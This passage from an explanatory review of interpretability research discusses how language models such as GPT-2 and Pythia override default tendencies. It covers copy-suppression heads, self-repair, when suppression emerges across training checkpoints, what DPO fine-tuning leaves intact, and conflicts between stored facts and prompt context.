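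GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them as predictions, so a head that simply attends to earlier copies of the current token might also pass this test. As a control, the researchers replaced the prediction vector on the query side with the representation of a token in the text, and the match became much weaker. L10H7 therefore attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict, not just to copies of the token it has just read.

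### How much of the head the mechanism explains

A head can contain a mechanism but mostly do something else. McDougall and colleagues therefore built a version of L10H7 that could do almost nothing except suppress copying, and measured how closely the model's predictions with this version in place matched those of the original model.

They restricted both the head's attention and its output. For attention, they kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position, according to the logit lens, and replaced the rest with averages. For output, they kept only the part of each contribution that lies along the attended token's own prediction vector, and only when that part was negative. When the restricted head attends to "love", it can lower the model's prediction of "love" and has little other effect.

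They then compared predictions using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p is the original model's distribution over the next token and q is the distribution after the intervention. If the two are identical, D is 0. The share of the head's effect that the mechanism explains is

1 − (average D with the stripped-down head) / (average D with the head's direct effect removed)

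Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the head's direct effect shifts predictions by 0.100 on average and the stripped-down head leaves a shift of 0.0231. The mechanism then explains 1 − 0.0231/0.100, or 76.9%, of the effect, the figure they report for L10H7. The first three rows below come from the same kind of intervention, and the last two come from a harsher test of the attention side.

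| What McDougall and colleagues restricted | Share of L10H7's effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention only (most predicted tokens) | 95.2% |
| Output only (lowering the attended token) | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Attention recalculated from the model's predictions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a learned correction for each token | 61% |

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. The stripped-down version recovers 82% of the head's improvement to average loss, but only 45% of its effect if changes in loss are added up without letting gains and losses cancel. The second figure is lower because the head has many small effects that copy suppression does not reproduce. L10H7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, but many of those heads also kept more than half of their effect when only their attention or only their output was restricted.

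For the question of exceptions, the gap between 95.2% and 25% matters more than the headline figure. In the stripped-down head, tokens that pass the filter keep their original attention weights. If L10H7 attended more strongly to "love" in a proverb than in a sentence where "love" was the right continuation, the stripped-down head would keep that difference, which would count toward the 76.9% without being explained. Computing the attention itself from the model's predictions, as in the two lower rows, loses much of the head's behaviour.

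The missing part might carry information about whether copying is appropriate, which an exception detector would need. Some evidence counts against this. In the sentences about names, the heads that write the predicted name into the residual stream also write the additional signal that L10H7 responds to, so the signal may just be another trace of the prediction. McDougall and colleagues examined the 57 of 6,000 predictions for which the corrected version did worst. In 39 of them, the original head had attended most to a capitalised word, which they take as a sign that their approximation had missed ordinary cases of copy suppression. They don't know what the additional signal represents, and say they cannot explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

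### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed to produce the answer. The drop was small because other heads changed their behaviour in response, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues selected eight backup name movers, which take over some of the copying once the usual heads are gone.

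McDougall and colleagues showed that copy suppression also causes self-repair. If nothing predicts "Mary", L10H7 stops suppressing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Removing the name movers removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 2. If backup heads then add 1, it falls by only 1, and a researcher who relied on this result would put the name movers' contribution at 1 instead of 3.

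McDougall and colleagues measured how much each head after the name movers contributed to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the self-repair is its change, y − x, divided by the sum of the changes over all these heads. The two negative heads together account for 39%. Most of that is copy suppression, since cutting the name movers' influence on the negative heads almost eliminates their preference for "Mary" over "John". Much of the rest comes from backup heads. Unlike the negative heads, they attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it and more once the prediction is gone, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to.

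Suppressors can also compensate for each other. L10H7 and L11H10 both respond to the predicted word, and L10H7 normally weakens the prediction before it reaches L11H10. If a researcher removes L10H7, the prediction reaches L11H10 at full strength and L11H10 suppresses it more. So if "love" does not come back when a researcher removes one head, another head may have suppressed it. This is one reason why a failure on the fourth test in the previous section is weak evidence.

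Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But copy suppression occurs in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot fully explain the self-repair that copy suppression causes. Negative heads are also easy to overlook, because a search that keeps only components that help produce the answer tends to leave out those that oppose it. When that happens, the resulting map of the circuit contains no sign of an override. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) presents the detection of two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, as a key advantage of its method over ACDC, an earlier automated method for finding circuits.

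### Evidence for the calibration reading

McDougall and colleagues tested part of the calibration interpretation by measuring each head's effect on entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible tokens. Most heads reduce entropy, as expected if they help the model settle on an answer. L10H7 increases it more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also increase it notably.

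They also measured overconfidence directly. A calibration curve compares the probabilities a model assigns with how often it turns out to be right. Their metric is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. To find each head's effect on overconfidence, they subtracted its direct contribution and recalculated the metric. L10H7 reduces overconfidence more than any other head, while most heads increase it.

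McDougall and colleagues write in their appendix that removing L10H7's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident, but they have probably reversed the two terms. If the head reduces overconfidence, as their own figure caption states, removing it should make the model more confident. The caption also agrees with the entropy result and with what the head writes to the logits.

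The head's record on ordinary text also fits the calibration reading. It improves predictions on average but makes almost as many worse as better. The previous section's example shows how a head can do both. There, a suppressor lowers a repeated word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and the word is right 60% of the time. When the word is right, the loss rises by about 0.41. When it is wrong, the probability left for all other words rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which lowers the loss by about 1.39. Such a suppressor would make most predictions worse but still reduce the average loss by about 0.31. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers also make more than a quarter of predictions worse.

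McDougall and colleagues are cautious about saying that L10H7 exists for calibration. The head might have formed to suppress naive copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect. It might also have formed because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score predictions, which gives the model a built-in tendency to predict the word it has just read. Negative heads also appear in models with separate matrices, so that cannot be the only cause, but it could help explain why the strongest ones they found are in models with a shared matrix. A head's role may also change between when it forms and the end of training. The section "Training checkpoints: whether the default comes first and survives" covers how suppressing heads develop.

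Other components have a clearer role in adjusting confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies entropy neurons, which are final-layer MLP neurons with large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit, because they write to the residual stream in directions that have little effect on the final readout. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector, and because the model rescales that vector to a standard length before computing logits, everything else in it shrinks. If the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, halving them to 2, 1 and 0 reduces the leading token's probability from 0.87 to 0.67. The study supports an earlier hypothesis by Wes Gurnee and colleagues that these neurons help with calibration. It also identifies token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to how common the token is.

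Pure rescaling lowers the model's confidence in its top answer but cannot change which answer ranks first, so an entropy neuron that only rescales cannot override a default by itself. L10H7 can, because it lowers one word's score and leaves most others unchanged, which lets a rival such as "war" overtake that word. If L10H7 serves calibration, it calibrates copying specifically.

Suppression also occurs outside attention heads. McDougall and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found neurons that suppress particular tokens. Thomas McGrath and colleagues also reported in 2023 that late MLP layers make the leading token less likely, and Lindsey and colleagues describe "confidence reduction" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature with that label could still respond to exceptions, since the label describes the feature's effect on the output and gives little information about what activates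 it.

### Whether L10H7 detects exceptions

The second test in the previous section is whether a suppressor responds to the exception or only to the strength of the default. Two experiments show that L10H7 responds to the default. In the sentences about names, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing other names. Before the replacement, the heads attended to "Mary" much more than to "John", but afterwards the difference in attention was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. In the second experiment, the researchers added varying amounts of one name mover's output to the input from which the negative heads compute their queries. The more they added, the more the heads attended to "Mary".

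"Mary" is also the right answer in these sentences, so the context doesn't make copying it an exception. The same is true of repeated random sequences, where L10H7 works against correctly continuing the repetition.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found the same thing with facts. They gave GPT-2 a prompt that stated a true fact and then asked the model to complete the same sentence again. Copying and factual knowledge both supported the same answer. They then multiplied the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 paid to the stated answer. With attention at five times its normal level, the model gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time, and at ten times less than 70%. The proportion fell steadily as they increased the attention. Multiplying attention by ten pushes a head well outside its normal range, so these percentages say little about how much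 harm the heads do in an unmodified model. But a head that suppressed only false or inappropriate copies should not have lowered a true one at any strength. (The section "Prompts that set stored facts against the context" discusses what such heads do when the prompt is false.)

This evidence does not rule out that L10H7 is partly sensitive to exceptions. A late undercutter's effect would also have to grow with the default, as the previous section explained, and the head might suppress a right answer less than an equally confident wrong one. Testing this would require pairs of prompts in which earlier layers predict a repeated word with equal confidence, but the word is right in only one. If L10H7 suppressed the word more when it was wrong, the head would carry some information about exceptions.

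Until someone finds such a difference, the proverb has a simpler explanation. L10H7 may lower "love" after "All's fair in love and" about as much as it would lower any equally confident copy, while other components that have learned the proverb raise "war". The suppression would then be a general discount on copying, and knowledge of the exception would enter through the competing boost to "war". Neither the head nor the other components would have to represent that copying fails here. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is consistent with everything McDougall and colleagues report about the head.

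L10H7 does better on some of the other tests. Copying is a general tendency in GPT-2 Small, since the name movers copy almost any name and induction heads continue sequences of random tokens that the model can't have memorised. It also remains active while L10H7 opposes it, because the head responds to the copied prediction and would have nothing to suppress without it. That counts against the combined-condition reading, on which the model would produce the right answer directly. Removing the head brings back "love" in the proverb but also strengthens correct predictions such as "Mary", as the calibration reading predicts.

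### A better candidate in the same circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced contains another group of heads that fits the default reading more closely. The name movers would copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if they attended to it. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 prevent this (the S stands for the subject, "John"). Other heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and the S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers' queries, which shifts their attention away from "John". Copying an earlier name is the default here, and repetition of the name is the exception.

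In Pollock's terms, this is undercutting. The S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from attending to "John", so they don't need to subtract anything from its logit. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers with activations from sentences without a repeated name, the name movers attended more to "John", so the default returned at least in part, as the fourth test requires. The S-inhibition signal also responds to the exception itself, since it carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and position matters more.

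If repetition is what counts as an exception, repeating "Mary" should disrupt the answer too. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names appeared twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control passages where the added sentence mentioned "John" instead. The control partly resembles the fifth test, which increases ordinary support for the default, because another mention of "John" gives a copying mechanism another chance to copy it. The model still almost always preferred "Mary". But the added mention also makes the repetition more obvious, so the control strengthens both the default and the exception and can't show which has priority.

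One can also describe this mechanism without defaults. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 Medium uses part of the same circuit to choose from a list of options in another task, about the colours of objects. On that view, the circuit selects one item from several, and "John" was never the default answer. The two descriptions are hard to separate because a head's attention weights sum to 1. Reducing attention to "John" increases attention to other tokens, so suppressing one name can be the same operation as selecting the other.

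### Other models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention-side weight test on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that wrote most strongly against the right name. They also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout and with separate matrices for reading tokens and scoring predictions, but the effect was weaker. They didn't study the mechanism in these models in as much detail. In one retrained version of GPT-2 Small, a head wrote less against the right name after the name movers were ablated, as L10H7 does, but it had attended equally to both names before the ablation.

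Head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium may be closer to an exception detector than L10H7 is. *Circuit Component Reuse* tentatively reports that it lowers the repeated name directly, without interfering with the heads that copy the right one. In the sentence about the store, it would lower "John" and leave "Mary" alone. A head could show this pattern on one task for other reasons, but we would expect it from a component that lowers a word because copying it would be a mistake.

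*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) finds similar heads in somewhat larger models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using sentences where a repeated name competes with the right one. In each fully trained model, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with an average and selected the head whose loss most weakened the preference for the right name. All three selected heads attend strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average attention of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 in order of model size. So these heads lower the wrong name's score, whereas L10H7 lowers the right name's score on sentences of this kind. But the procedure selects the head that helps most, so it would miss a head like L10H7. The results show that models of this size contain heads that suppress the repeated name on this task, but not whether those heads also suppress correct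 copies elsewhere.

Suppression in Pythia-6.9B looks more like suppression in GPT-2. When Campregher and colleagues increased selected heads' attention to a true answer in the prompt tenfold, the model repeated that answer less than 70% of the time. Otherwise, it mostly wrote "the" or "also". These heads, too, can suppress copying when the answer is true.

Suppression can also happen in parallel with copying. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers to sort lists and found heads that suppress the same tokens that other heads copy. In GPT-2, the main suppressing heads come after copying heads and respond to their output. In the sorting models, both kinds of head work from the same input, and their effects meet only when the model adds them together. The copying head dominates the result, and the suppressing head adjusts it slightly. The suppressing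 head cannot be correcting a mistake that the copying head has already made, because it does not receive that head's output.

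## Training checkpoints: whether the default comes first and survives

A finished model does not show the order in which it learned its parts. If one head copies a name and another lowers that name's logit, the copying may have come first and the suppression later, as a correction, or the two may have developed together. Researchers can distinguish these histories with checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 143,000, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

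The order of learning matters most for the combined-condition reading, on which a model handles the exceptional case directly and never has a default to cancel. If a model first gets the exceptional cases wrong by applying a general tendency to them, and only later gets them right, then it had that tendency at least for a while.

### A period of preferring the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin tested Pythia models at checkpoints throughout training on the name task from the previous section, where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the repeated name. They counted an answer as correct if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John", so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below that within the first 2,000 steps, and later rose to nearly 100%. At the lowest point, which they call the floor, the 160-million-parameter model was correct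 on only 31.7% of prompts.

The model's general text prediction improved during this period, so its average loss did not show the setback. Loss on a fixed sample from its training corpus fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, the low point of the setback, and to 2.68 at step 10,000.

The early default is only a weak preference for the repeated name ("John") over the right one ("Mary"). At the floor, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and its top prediction was some other word on almost 99% of prompts.

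The dip also appears in other training runs and with other prompts. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine more 160M runs that differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in every run, and the lowest values ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with an average of 27.7%. In the original 160M model, the lowest accuracy was 34.2% with new names and new sentence templates, and 2.9% on 34 handwritten sentences with more varied grammar.

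### What the copying heads contribute

To find a cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the floor and kept the heads whose replacement helped the right name. This left 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model. They then replaced all the selected heads' outputs together at the final position, using each head's average output on prompts where no name occurred twice. An output from a single other prompt could have carried a rival name and lowered "John" for that reason, but an average over many names favours no particular rival. They used separate prompts to select heads, compute averages and measure the effect.

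The replacement moved the logit difference towards the right name at all three model sizes, by 0.804 at 160M, 0.285 at 410M and 0.381 at 1B. A stricter measure also requires the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, and that gain was clearly above zero at 160M and 410M but not at 1B. The selected heads probably explain less than half of the wrong preference at 410M, since the average logit difference was −0.702, although that average comes from a different set of prompts.

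These results show that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test for copying, the researchers replaced what the heads read at the first mention of "John" with what they would have read if a different name had been there, and left the second "John" unchanged. If the heads merely boosted whichever name occurred twice, the swap should have made little difference. Instead, the boost moved to the substituted name. At 160M, the original name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. The larger models showed smaller shifts in the same directions.

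The early model also seems to have no special rule favouring repeated names. Such a rule should make two mentions of a name raise its logit by more than the sum of what each mention adds alone, but they raised it by less at every floor. Ordinary copying is enough to explain the preference, because the copying heads can copy "John" from two positions and "Mary" from only one.

### The suppressing head develops later

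Dahiya and Blondin traced back through training the heads described in the previous section, one in each finished model, that attend to the second "John" and lower its logit. When accuracy was at its floor, the head in the 160M model put 0.9% of its attention on the second "John" and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it put 85% of its attention there. In the 410M model, the head's attention to the second "John" rose from 6% to 72% over the same interval. In the 1B model, which they measured only at the floor and at the end of training, it rose from 1.4% to 53%.

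A head could grow stronger as accuracy recovers without causing the recovery. To test whether it was the cause, the researchers copied the head's weights from the fully trained model into the checkpoint where accuracy was lowest and left the rest of that checkpoint unchanged. The head then computed its output from the early model's own activations. This alone reversed the average preference at every model size.

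| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the floor | 0.317 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
| Share of the eventual improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy of the finished model without the head | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

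Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together recovered at most 10.7%, so the effect depends on which mature weights are added. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left accuracy below 0.5 at both sizes where the researchers tried it, so the early head had not been doing the right computation too weakly.

In the 410M model, adding the mature versions of eight heads that promote the right name raised the recovered share of the improvement from 67.9% to 88.1%. The mature model's answer therefore depends on competition as well as suppression.

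### Whether the copying survives

The third of the five tests is whether the cause of a default is still present when the default is overridden. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the replacement on the same set of copying heads at later checkpoints. The benefit became much smaller and was no longer consistent. In the released 160M model it eventually reversed, which means the heads had begun to contribute to the right answer.

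This rules out a simple account in which the early circuit stays the same and a suppressor is added later. But the heads may still be copying. In GPT-2 Small, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the right one. If something similar developed in Pythia, the same copying heads would hurt performance on the task early in training and improve it later. The default would survive as a tendency to copy names, and the exception would change which name the heads copy. This is a conjecture, but it shows how a head's effect could change without the head losing its old function.

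The fourth test is to remove the suppressor and see whether the default returns. Replacing the main suppressing head in the finished models lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, in order of model size, but the preference remained correct on most prompts (last row of the table). The test therefore failed, but the failure is not very informative. A separate search found 14 heads in the released 160M model that work against the repeated name, so removing one leaves many others in place.

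### Other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained independently. At step 1,500, both models favored the repeated name. At this step, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output on a matching prompt without the repetition improved the logit difference by 1.123 in one model and 1.472 in the other. Doing the same for the head that later became the main suppressor changed almost nothing. By the end of training, both replacements made the answer worse. The order of development was the same in both models, although the main suppressor was a different head in each.

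The evidence from OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, is more limited. Early in training, its accuracy was 0.437, and replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the name improved the logit difference by only 0.045. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 5.137. Information at that position went from slightly harmful to essential, but this experiment does not identify copying or suppressing heads. The researchers limit their full account to the three Pythia models and don't claim that the others use the same circuit.

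The dip was deeper on a task that states the capital of one place, then the capital of another, and then asks for the first again. The 160M model's accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000 and ended at 91.7%. The head that later lowered the competing answer had little effect during the dip. No reversal appeared on subject-verb agreement, where a nearby noun competes with the true subject, so learning to resolve a conflict does not always involve a temporary failure of this kind.

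### Learning an override later does not make it an exception

The early dip fits the default reading, but a weighted sum can produce one too if the model learns its terms at different speeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference for the right name after training time t is

preference(t) = s(t) − c(t), where c(t) = 1 − e^(−t) and s(t) = 4(1 − e^(−t/10))

Here c is the push from copying and s is the push from suppression. At t = 0, the preference is 0. At t = 1, copying has reached 0.63 and suppression 0.38, so the preference is −0.25. By t = 10, it is +1.53. Although nothing gives suppression priority, the model starts at chance, drops below it and then rises above it, because suppression grows more slowly than copying but ends up larger.

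Two of Dahiya and Blondin's experiments suggest that how often each pattern occurs in the training data affects how learning proceeds. In the first, they trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. If all three differed, the right answer was the last symbol. If the third repeated the first, the right answer was the middle one. All three differed in 90% to 98% of the examples. In all ten runs, accuracy on the rarer kind fell below chance. Any learner that fits the common pattern first would show the same dip, whatever it ended up computing. The dip therefore doesn't establish that the transformers learned a rule with an exception, although we would naturally describe the task that way.

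The second experiment mixed sentences from the name task into ordinary text. When these made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped below 0.5 and then recovered to about 0.9 in the main run. At 30%, accuracy did not dip. Without any of these sentences, the model never learned to prefer the right name. Whether a visible default stage appears can therefore depend on how common the task's examples are in training.

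Some components also develop late without opposing earlier ones or acting as exceptions to them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked two kinds of head in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, while function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appeared around step 16,000. The study suggests that function-vector heads take longer to develop because they are more complex.

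Changing how copying develops would be a stronger test than observing the order of development. Dahiya and Blondin say they don't know why copying comes first, and that finding out would require changing the data or intervening during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) may offer a suitable method. It suppresses induction throughout training by leaving selected tokens out of the training loss. If heads that lower repeated names still appeared in a model without copying, they could not have developed as a correction to copying. If they didn't appear, suppression would depend on copying, which is expected under both the default reading and the calibration reading. Separating the default reading from a weighted sum would still require the fifth test, which increases the ordinary support for the default.

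### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, narrower dataset. We know which behaviour came first, so the question is whether fine-tuning erases the old tendency or overrides it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early answer in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They took small transformers that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could keep its old count and add a constant. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. They often found it in a few weights or neurons in the later half of the model, and removing those restored the original counting. A simple classifier could still recover the old answer from the fine-tuned model's activations.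 These models pass the third and fourth tests. But the constant applies to every string in the new task, so the wrapper is an override but not an exception. The researchers had also designed the data to make this shortcut possible.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, when they trained GPT-2 Medium to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model has MLP neurons whose output vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, but the neurons became less active because small changes across many layers shifted the residual stream away from the values that trigger them.

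In Pollock's terms, this is closer to undercutting than to rebutting, because the neurons contribute less in the first place and nothing has to cancel their output. Lee and colleagues also restored the toxic behaviour, which is evidence that the training bypassed the capability without removing it.

Later work keeps the conclusion about bypassing but revises the mechanism. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.210, so the neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect. In the model where they mattered least, they account for about 2.5%.

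The rest comes from many small shifts in opposite directions. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons wrote less toxicity into the residual stream than before, and the others wrote more. The reduction is what remains after these shifts partly cancel, which is very close to the weighted-sum reading. Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of about 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those that promote toxicity and raising those that oppose it. They applied this rule to every prompt, and toxicity fell at least as far as it had under DPO in all four models. This shows that a uniform discount can have the same effect as DPO without any component that detects when an exception is due, though it doesn't prove that DPO works the same way.

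Two later sections cover fine-tuned behaviours that do depend on a condition. Chat models decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names, partly by reusing features the base model already had, and they refuse requests that they represent as harmful.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reversed the order of events by editing a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuning the model. Here too, the later training overrode the earlier change without erasing it. The steered behaviour could fade substantially even though fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. A return to the old behaviour therefore doesn't prove that training has removed whatever was overriding it.

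### How long the old tendency lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that bypassed tendencies can eventually disappear, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted half. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the context, they still represented it almost exactly like a retained one with the same meaning, and could still use it to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

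Luo and colleagues attribute the two stages to different causes. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is. If the changes to a weight keep pointing the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs fluctuate at random, it moves only about η√t. Covering a distance d therefore takes

t ≈ d/η steps with a consistent push, and t ≈ (d/η)² steps with random noise.

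Cutting the learning rate to a third should triple the time given by the first formula and multiply the time given by the second by nine. When the researchers varied the learning rate, the loss of the behaviour followed the first formula and the loss of the representations followed the second. They also changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down expansions that were already unlikely, and the representations decayed at the same rate as before. So the decay seems to come from accumulated noise rather than continued suppression.

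The result of the third test therefore depends on how long the model has been fine-tuned. A model can pass after short fine-tuning and fail after long fine-tuning, even though its outputs avoid the deleted expansions in both cases. After long fine-tuning, the model may have no default left to override, which would make it more like the field guide that has no entry for those expansions.

The pattern was similar in an eight-layer model that Luo and colleagues pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to degrade only after about step 100. If the researchers reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but afterwards it relearned the language much less readily. In two larger models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters,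 they saw this separation between output and representations only in limited cases. When suppression begins may also matter. In *DETER* (2026), suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining withstood later training better than unlearning it after pretraining, and the advantage grew with model size.

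## Prompts that set stored facts against the context

Pretraining teaches a model facts as well as habits such as copying, and a prompt can contradict those facts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the statement "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model answers "London" if it copies from the prompt and "Warsaw" if it relies on its training.

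Neither answer is clearly the default. "Warsaw" could be the default because it is right in almost every text, in which case the statement about London introduces an exception for this text. Copying could also be the default, as in "All's fair in love and", with an exception when the copied statement is false. Specificity decides the penguin case but not this one, because both pieces of information concern the same capital. In Reiter's terms, two defaults conflict and something else has to determine which one applies. The right answer also depends on the situation, since "London" is correct in a novel set in an alternative Europe and "Warsaw" is correct when marking a pupil's homework.

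### Recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls a fact when nothing in the prompt contradicts it, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's effect on the logits by the words it came from. They found four kinds of contribution. For a prompt about the capital of Poland, these would be:

- Subject heads attend to "Poland" and raise facts about Poland, including ones the prompt doesn't ask for.
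- Relation heads attend to "capital" and raise many capitals, largely regardless of the country.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many capitals.

Subject heads often raise irrelevant facts. One of them still raised "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from. "Warsaw" wins because it is both a fact about Poland and a capital, so it gets support from both directions, even if no single component ranks it first. With invented numbers:

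| | From "Poland" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Polish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| London | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the prompt also states that the capital is London and copying heads add 3 to that word's score, "London" outscores "Warsaw" by 4.5 to 3.5. No component has lowered the score for "Warsaw" or marked the prompt as an exception.

This is the best support for the weighted-sum reading. Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each raise the right answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and they reinforce one another on that answer. Their example is a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always adds 1.5 to the score for "false". Only multiples of 6 score 2 for "true", which is more than 1.5, so a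 sum with a fixed bias can detect a combination of conditions that no single part detects.

The finding is that the contributions to a logit come from several different sources, each inadequate alone. That they add up is not new, since a logit is a sum in any transformer. The sources aren't fully independent, because information about the subject spreads to the later words of the prompt. Mixed heads therefore often favour the right answer even when they read it from the relation. Chughtai and colleagues also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their dataset is small and handwritten, and none of its prompts sets context against memory, so the study can't show whether the weights stay the same when the two conflict.

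### A memory head that knows geography

Yu and colleagues studied conflicts between stored facts and the context by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 false statements. Most of these statements probably never appeared in the training data, so a model is unlikely to have a separate feature for each one. This makes the combined-condition reading harder to defend here, though a model could still have a general feature for contradictions.

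One study measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured the memorised city over the one in the prompt. The researchers then chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" and multiplied each head's value vectors, which determine what it writes, by a constant. The unmodified model gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised city 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 changed these rates to 86.2% and 4%.

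The negative multiplier makes a head that normally promotes "Warsaw" suppress it, so the result overstates how much the model normally relies on this head. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that recall also depends on MLP layers, which their intervention did not change.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to other facts using CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, such as which company makes a product. With the same heads and multipliers, both memorised and in-context answers became less common, and the model gave more answers that were neither. The memory head's weights may explain this, since the words it promotes most strongly are mostly geographical. The head seems to add evidence about places as one term in a sum, rather than select between memory and context.

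### Whether facts win by suppressing falsehoods

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, proposed a different explanation of how a stored fact overrides the context. Their prompts state a false sentence, then repeat it without its last word. The Polish example would be "Redefine: The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". On 10,000 prompts built from CounterFact, GPT-2 Small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one 96% of the time.

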